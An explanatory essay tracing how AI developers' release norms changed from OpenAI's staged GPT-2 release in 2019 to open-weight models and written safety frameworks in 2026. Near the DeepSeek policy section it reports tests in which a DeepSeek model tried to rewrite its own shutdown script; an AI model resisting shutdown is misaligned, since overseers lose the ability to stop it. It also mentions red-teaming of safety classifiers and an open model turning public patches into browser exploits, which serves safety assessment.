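# How the norms for releasing frontier AI models have changed since the staged release of GPT-2

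## What OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019

A release norm is what AI developers usually do, and what others expect of them, when deciding who gets access to a new model, when, and after what checks. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, that norm has changed a great deal since 2019. In February of that year OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text generator named GPT-2 but, for fear of misuse, did not release the full version until nine months later. Developers later routinely published far stronger models, many as free downloads, and many people came to see the caution of 2019 as excessive. In 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also kept a new model from the public. To judge whether developers changed their standards because they had learned something, or let them slip as everyone got used to stronger models, we have to start with what OpenAI did in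 2019 and the reasons it gave at the time.

### Models, weights and access

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts text. OpenAI trained it to guess the next word from all the words before it. A program that does this well can also write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. The team found the pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well.

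Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Their values at the end of training are called the model's weights, and these are the expensive part to produce. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with a short program, while anyone else has to gather the data and pay for the training again.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. OpenAI gave the fairly harmless example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write new ones with a specified star rating, but the same procedure can be used to produce propaganda.

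How a developer gives people access to a model determines how much control it keeps. If it publishes the weights (open weights), anyone can download, copy and fine-tune the model, and the developer can't see how they use it or take it back. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests, so the developer can monitor, limit or cut off their use. In early 2019, researchers expected developers to publish weights. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier.

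### The February announcement

GPT-2 wrote well for a 2019 model, but it was unreliable. It could stay coherent for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI judged about half of its samples reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The announcement's featured sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, reportedly took ten attempts.

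On 14 February OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It kept back the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model. It named four misuses that it could imagine:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of people online
- automated production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automated spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

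People could already do all of these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would let them do so cheaply and at scale.

OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, and said in the same post that it was not sure the decision was right. It also said that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, so it hoped only that the delay would mean fewer groups had such a model at first and give the field more time to discuss what to do. OpenAI's charter had already predicted, nearly a year earlier, that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published.

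The phrase "too dangerous to release", now associated with GPT-2, came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The next day, Cockburn's (2019) article in the Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the phrase to the developers, but none of the OpenAI passages it quoted contains it. By the summer, even other researchers were repeating the phrase in quotation marks. The paraphrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model over "concerns about malicious applications". But it omits OpenAI's uncertainty and its stated aim of trying out a procedure, so a reader who knows only the headline will think that OpenAI confidently predicted harm.

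### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI had no schedule for further releases and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced the staged release that people now associate with GPT-2. It would publish a family of models one at a time, from small to large, and study the effects after each step.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
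|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (at first reported as 117 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (at first reported as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Six-month report, template contract for sharing models |
| November | about 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

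OpenAI corrected the figures for the two smallest models without changing the models. The older figures came from a counting error, according to a note in its *gpt-2* code repository.

The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the fullest account of OpenAI's reasoning. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, so a misjudgment about releasing a small model would do less harm. If people misused it, OpenAI would find out and could respond before releasing the stronger version. The delay was also meant to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to get used to the need to trust written text a little less. Norms for publishing such models might form in the meantime.

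When OpenAI decided in May whether to release the 355-million-parameter model, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model still needed, how soon others would publish something similar, what uses had appeared so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged the model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and thought many groups could already train something as good. It said it was unsure about several of these factors.

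While the larger models stayed private, OpenAI gave four research partners access to them. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect GPT-2's text after the model is fine-tuned. Some partners received the model itself under contract, and others used it through a secure interface, a small-scale form of hosted access. The contract barred partners from sharing the model or using it commercially. It also required them to report on their work every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

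OpenAI also tried to involve others in developing publication norms. In March it held a discussion on the subject with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations to which it belonged. In June the two began a joint project on these norms, which was still unpublished when the final report came out in November.

Solaiman and colleagues closed with three recommendations, each prompted by a difficulty they had met. They had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, so they asked for agreed frameworks. They had negotiated every partnership from scratch, so they wanted shared infrastructure for outside risk analysis, perhaps vetting researchers once for access to several models. Before the announcement they had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems, and even afterwards they mostly could not find out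 how far replication efforts had got. They urged laboratories to talk to one another before publishing, because the effect of one developer's restraint depends on what the others do.

### Objections and replies

In its summary of the year, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that machine-learning researchers were often critical, while people in AI policy largely approved. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics were saying the day after the announcement that the model was nothing special, that it was mainly a bigger version of one OpenAI had already published, and that the only reason to withhold it was publicity.

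There was some evidence for the charge of hype. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while academics could not, and that one of the resulting headlines was about a robot apocalypse. Critics wanted a risk assessment, but OpenAI had offered a list of possible misuses. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the argument then shifted to overheated press coverage, and the questions OpenAI had wanted to raise got lost.

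Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought his colleagues were missing the point. Every layperson he had talked to was stunned by GPT-2, and in technology the hard part is often showing that something can be done at all. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, conceded that a developer could exaggerate a danger to justify keeping a valuable product to itself. She proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are holding it back, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. By that standard, OpenAI's disclosure in February was middling. It published samples, test scores and its reasons, but no real analysis of the risks until August.

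A more lasting worry concerned open science. EFF feared that if a respected laboratory could decide on its own to stop publishing in full, private companies would take it as permission to do the same, and a collaborative field would become an arms race between corporations. Some critics suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI". EFF wanted OpenAI at least to give academics the full model, and the partnerships announced in May partly met this request, for four institutions. Defenders answered that the stakes had changed. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Crootof added that a developer can always release a model later but can never take it back, a point that recurs in later arguments about open weights. She also warned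 that anyone who applied this reasoning strictly would never release anything.

EFF also disliked the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor, waits for a repair and then publishes. EFF objected that fake news has no vendor and no repair, and that in February OpenAI had given no date for publication. The objection about the date was fair at the time, and the staged release later resolved it, but the objection about the vendor still stands. Howard made better use of the comparison by considering the people who would be caught unprepared. He did not want a norm that let developers expose everyone to a new threat without notice.

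The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler doubted that there was much of a threat, though nobody could settle the question in July 2019. He argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019) that the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls who exploit deep-seated hatreds, and that making text easier to produce would change little.

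The objection that did the most damage was that the model was easy to copy. Howard worked out the price. The previous GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. At the rental prices of the time that came to about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Such a price would stop a small organisation or a curious individual. It would not stop a foreign government planning to interfere in an election, which was the case that worried him most. Withholding the model would thus keep it from many potential defenders and few serious attackers. Against this he set the months of warning that a delay would buy, and he ended by saying that he did not know which choice was right. (The barrier did not last long in any case. By 2024, as Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted, training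 a model of that class cost around $20.)

By August some observers had taken a middle position. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had done little good because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but questioned the publicity. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice. He said the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them because it had none.

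If the staged release was partly a rehearsal, as this defence holds, then evidence that GPT-2 did little harm counts against only part of the case for caution. That case is also harder to refute, because a rehearsal can succeed however little harm the model does.

### Two student copies and Grover

Howard had guessed that a successful copy would take at least a couple of months. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, thought he had one by June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about a week on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's. On 6 June he set out his plan to publish it in defiance of OpenAI's strategy and invited people to argue him out of it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, and announced on 13 June that he would not release the weights. Crootof described this decision as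 an effort to help forge norms of responsible release.

Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* posted the same day, he compared the two models on standard tests of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Withholding it therefore protected very little, although someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. The case is better evidence about the norm, because someone who had no obligation to OpenAI and had publicly disagreed with its decision gave way after a week of argument.

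In August two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience in language modelling, trained and published a model that matched GPT-2 on most tests. Google donated the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was not. They thought publishing the weights would help defenders more than attackers, because many others could train a similar model and the best detectors of machine-written text were themselves language models.

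They had built their copy on the code of Grover, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute that writes whole fake news articles, including the headline and author. Grover's developers released the smaller models to everyone but gave the largest, Grover-Mega, only to researchers who applied; more than 30 teams got it. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, said in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired this arrangement. Although both groups were trying to be responsible, Grover's published code made it easier to copy the model OpenAI was holding back, a small example of the coordination problem in OpenAI's third recommendation.

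Zellers otherwise leaned towards openness. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), he and his colleagues found that Grover was the best available detector of its own articles, catching about 92 percent of them. They concluded that if developers kept generators private, everyone else would have little recourse against an attacker who trained one. Zellers thought that existing generators were too weak and too hard to steer to do much damage, and that a serious adversary would train something bigger. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release can help defenders but replied that it also enables misuse, and that no detector is impenetrable. Their best detector of GPT-2's text was built on a model that does not generate text, which weakens the claim that defenders need the generator.

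Zellers was not satisfied with his own vetting either, because checking every applicant took time and his team had made up the rules by itself. Some months later the team dropped the restriction and released Grover-Mega in full. The team explained in the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that the model was of little use to anyone outside the field and that other large language models were by then public, so releasing theirs would do little harm. The second reason would have applied even if Grover-Mega had been more dangerous than the team first thought, as long as others had released something comparable.

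Other developers also held back models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, withheld the larger version of a chatbot and explained how people could misuse it. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that models of that size were already public. For a few months in 2019, it looked as if OpenAI's caution might become the norm.

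### Why OpenAI released the full model

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. When OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter weights in November, larger language models were already available to the public. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete staged release to study.

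Some of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model bore on its original fears. OpenAI had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence of anyone attempting it. It had also seen many beneficial uses, including tools that complete code and correct grammar. Its partners at Cornell had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version already in circulation. These findings gave OpenAI grounds to think that the added danger was small. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged a large gap in this evidence, because monitoring forums could reveal what amateurs were planning, but a government or a sophisticated criminal group would not have announced its plans there.

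The other reason was that secrecy had stopped working. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions, and motivated people could build the rest themselves. This is a good reason to stop withholding a model, but it is not evidence that the model is safe, since it would apply equally to a dangerous one that several groups had copied. OpenAI gave both kinds of reason in November 2019, and because both supported release, nobody had to decide which mattered more. People have since disagreed about what OpenAI's approach had been. In 2025 Miles Brundage, an author of the final report and by then OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting the history of the launch (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

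## How stronger models came to be released openly

After OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, other developers released the weights of far stronger models. But the developer of the strongest model at any given time has nearly always kept its weights private. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that closed models have consistently performed best in its evaluations. Since 2019, release norms have loosened in some respects and tightened in others.

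### The parts of a release norm

An observer can measure five things, at least roughly:

- who gets access, and whether they get the weights or only the use of a hosted model
- how long the developer waits after it has finished training
- what tests the developer and outside experts run before release
- what the developer publishes about the model, such as its training data, its code and its test results
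- how capable a model has to be before the developer takes any of this trouble

The wait between training and release is hard to measure because developers seldom say when they finished training, so people usually count from the announcement. GPT-4 is an exception, since OpenAI says it finished training the model in August 2022, about seven months before launching it in March 2023. GPT-2's full release came nine months after its announcement, so on this measure OpenAI's practice had changed little.

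OpenAI's release of GPT-4 differed from that of GPT-2 in several ways. More than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before the launch, while GPT-2 had four partner institutions. Anyone who paid for a subscription could then use GPT-4, but OpenAI did not publish the weights. It also withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition and safety, whereas in 2019 it had described GPT-2 well enough for two master's students to build a copy.

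### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the ways of giving access to a model on a six-level scale from closed to open. One level is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Irene Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's final GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face.

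| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Staged | More access step by step over a period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app in which to type requests | Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
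| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

At several of these levels, the developer also chooses whether to give access to everyone or only to people it has approved. Solaiman thought approval was unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share the files with each other, though it does make access somewhat harder.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes closed from open-weight models by whether people can download them or only use them through an API. Developers cannot undo a release for download. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which people use a model through an interface that permits some uses and blocks others, without holding a copy they could alter. This gives developers an alternative to publishing everything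 or nothing. Solaiman notes that outside researchers can work through an API while the developer keeps track of what they do, but that some attacks on a model require only the ability to send it requests.

Solaiman placed the prominent models of 2018 to 2022 on her scale and found that developers had mostly been open until GPT-2 and had restricted access more often since. They still tended to publish language models with fewer than six billion parameters, but developers, especially large companies, usually kept stronger models closed. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to close a model completely, and OpenAI was the most likely to restrict access without closing it. Besides caution, Solaiman pointed to the growing number of large companies that could afford to build such models, which meant that large companies had more models to close.

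Access to the strongest models' weights tightened in the three years after GPT-2. Over the same period, the models that people could download became much stronger because other organisations set out to build open counterparts.

### From CTRL to Stable Diffusion, 2019–2022

Before OpenAI had completed its staged release of GPT-2, two companies published larger models without staging them. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a text generator with 1.6 billion parameters, arguing that openness and replicability are central to science. In October Google released T5, which turns one text into another, for example a question into an answer. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters. Google also published the model's training data and code to help other researchers.

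OpenAI, by contrast, did not release the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that it described in May 2020. In June it began offering access through an API to people on a waiting list. Only one of its three reasons for keeping the weights concerned safety, which was that it could respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own servers. The other two were that paid access would fund its research and that few others could afford to run so large a model. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, explaining that its safeguards had improved.

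Volunteers formed EleutherAI in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Its founders included Connor Leahy, the student who had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Leahy now argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study, and that well-funded organisations could already build their own. The group released GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) in March 2021, GPT-J (6 billion) that June and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) in February 2022. It also released the Pile, the collection of text it had trained these models on.

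In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3 in size and performance. Meta said it wanted to let more people study such models, and it published its engineers' logbook of the training run. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, followed in July. Users did not have to apply for it, but they had to accept a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. More than 1,000 researchers had built BLOOM through BigScience, a public project with over 30 working groups on topics from the choice of data to the carbon footprint.

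Image generators split in a similar way within a few months. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted people gradually from a waiting list so that it could learn about misuse on a small scale. It opened the service to everyone in September and added an API in November. Stability AI, a London start-up, also planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted version and then as weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. The company officially published them in August. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said he trusted the public with the technology and did not want a few companies to control it.

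### From LLaMA to Kimi, 2023–2026

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, saying this was to prevent misuse. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, for commercial as well as academic use. The licence required only the very largest companies to ask permission. Meta argued that openness would make the models safer because many more people could look for faults. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which came close to the best closed models of the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added that the company did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, and that giving a model away cost it little because it did not earn its money by selling access to models.

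The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this method to the public four months earlier with o1-preview. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that he saw open release as more a matter of culture than of business.

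By 2026 a different developer was taking the lead in open-weight models every few months. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Xiaomi, a maker of consumer electronics and electric cars, took the lead in September with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that model led in early December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December.

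These models can do things that nobody considered in the debate over GPT-2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers at the institute gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

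Developers released the weights of stronger models, but not fuller documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. By that measure, EleutherAI's early models were more open than the leading open-weight models of 2026.

### How many months open models trail

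We can estimate how long it took for capabilities to become available to download by taking five levels of capability that OpenAI reached first, under some restriction, and looking for an open-weight model that matched each one.

The answer depends on what counts as equally good. GPT-4 and o1 can be compared with other models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks appeared after GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the measures for these two models are cruder. For GPT-2, the measure is the Brown University students' comparison, in which their copy matched the original on most tests. For GPT-3, the table uses the number of parameters.

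| Level | First available under restriction | Comparable open-weight model | Grounds for comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | Similar results on most tests | 6 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 against 175 billion parameters | 25 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | ECI of 129.1 against 126.0 | 16 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | ECI of 139.9 against 136.0 | 4 |
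| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, July 2025 | ECI of 145.8 against 142.8 | nearly 8 |

The lags for GPT-4 and o1 are upper limits, since a less prominent model may have reached the same score sooner. The lag for GPT-3 is the least reliable because it is based on parameter count, which doesn't measure how well a model was trained. BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages, may not have matched GPT-3 in English. If a model that researchers had to apply for counts as openly released, OPT-175B shortens the GPT-3 lag to 23 months.

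Small changes in the test can also move the dates by months. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and the new version scored 0.6 points below o1 on the ECI, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Counting it as a match reduces the lag for o1 to less than six months. OpenAI's revised GPT-4 of June 2023 scored only 121.8, and Meta's Llama 3 70B passed that score in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's original launch.

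Raschka worked in the opposite direction. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the release of its weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. He used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since o1-preview's release. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind, although open models had taken 16 months to reach GPT-4's level.

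The two results are compatible because closed models improved slowly during those 16 months. GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024, scored less than two points above the first GPT-4 on the ECI, so an open model that passed GPT-4 was also close to the frontier. The 16 months measure how long a given capability remained restricted, and the 71 days measure how far behind the frontier a particular open model was at release.

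Epoch AI's own estimates are averages of daily lags. For each day, it finds the best open-weight model and the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between that date and the day being measured. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It applies a lenient test, counting the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

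Using this method, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of that year. That lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher, as in the table above. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

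Epoch AI thinks it may be understating the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, and found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI also cautions that closed developers do not always release their best models, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and that the index can include only models with enough public results.

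The lag also differs by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that AISI had estimated four to seven months in July.

Raschka's latest figures are at the lower end of this range. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by 3 December, since the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. All the recent estimates are between about two and ten months, well below the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but they don't show that the gap has kept closing since early 2025.

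### What it costs to reproduce GPT-2

An open-weight release saves other people the cost of training, and for older levels of capability that cost has almost vanished. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the original GPT-2 took 168 hours to train on 32 of Google's specialised chips. At the time, each chip cost $8 an hour, for a total of about $43,000. In January 2026, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported outperforming GPT-2 after about three hours of training on a single machine with eight graphics processors, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

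The record has since come down to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog. At the hourly rate in Karpathy's example, about $24 for the machine, one run costs roughly $40. (The figure of $20 that circulated in 2024 was for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.)

Karpathy trained a more modern model, rather than a copy of GPT-2, until it exceeded GPT-2's average on 22 standard tests. The comparison is therefore of ability, not of the exact text the models write. The price covers only the final run, and excludes the years other people had spent finding better methods and collecting better data.

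The computation needed to match stronger models has also fallen, though less dramatically. In Epoch AI's data, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴, a sixth as many, and scored 14 points higher on the index.

### Open-weight developers that held back

In the clear cases from 2025 and 2026 where open-weight developers held back a model on safety grounds, they eventually released the weights. OpenAI, for example, postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in August.

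Z.ai came closer to the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to do this by having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

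Z.ai presented the model as a gift to defenders and acknowledged that it would have no control over the weights after publishing them. By 24 September, Hedlin had listed GLM-5.3 among the capable open-weight models. As with GPT-2, partners got access before the public, but Z.ai had planned a two-week wait.

A developer that offers hosted access to a model may delay or withhold its weights for purely commercial reasons, so the choice does not show that the developer was worried about misuse. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Within three days it had to stop taking subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other companies publish some models and sell access to others. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models but offered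 Qwen3-Max only through an API, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026.

Testing before open release has become more elaborate. Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the model to find out the worst it could do. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reported that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. For stronger models, it proposed widening access in stages, from a monitored API towards open weights, and taking each step only when the evidence supports it.

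DeepSeek went further by publishing a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that sets out when it would refuse to release a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that hosted access and open weights require separate approval. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and assigns it to one of three tiers.

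Under DeepSeek's risk management policy, an L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and the company can publish it after standard checks. An L2 model equals or beats the best open-weight model but does not reach the closed frontier, and it needs further analysis, risk-reduction measures and the approval of an ethics committee. An L3 model has reached the closed frontier in at least one area, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only with documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines. The ethics committee has at least seven members. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the members come from inside the company, including its product and operations teams, and that the committee invites outside experts when necessary.

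DeepSeek also has to test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, because those filters are not included with the weights. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent with them. Future releases must come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

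On paper, this policy tightens testing, documentation and approval. But the level at which the extra caution begins is not fixed, because DeepSeek judges its less capable models by what others have already published, as AI21 Labs did in 2019. A model that belongs in L2 today will belong in L1 as soon as someone else publishes a stronger one.

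## Written thresholds for caution and how they were revised

DeepSeek's policy is a recent example of a safety framework, a document in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it decided what to do as it went along and had no rule that outsiders could hold it to. A written threshold lets outsiders check whether a developer kept its promise and, if the developer changes the threshold, ask whether its reasons relate to the danger.

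### How a biological threshold works

Every framework links a danger, the level of ability at which a model poses it (the capability threshold), a test for that ability, and the precautions that follow. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the danger that a model could give amateurs the knowledge they lack to make a biological or chemical weapon of a known kind. A model reaches the threshold when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

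Anthropic starts by giving a model quick tests, such as questions about biology. If the model does badly, Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is low. A model that does well may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory, so researchers also try to measure uplift. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. In an uplift study, one group typically works with the model and another with only the internet.

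If Anthropic can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, it applies precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, block content that could help someone build a weapon, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the weights because a thief could run the model without these safeguards. Together, the measures should support a strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

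None of this obliges Anthropic to withhold the model. OpenAI's main precaution in 2019 was delay, but a company with a framework can release a very strong model as soon as its safeguards are ready. This approach works only for hosted access, because the classifiers do not come with a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers of open-weight models should therefore set more conservative triggers. Concordia AI wrote that framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

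OpenAI has a similar threshold, which it calls High. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, newer models don't become part of the baseline as they are released. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. DeepSeek's lower tiers have no fixed baseline.

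### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

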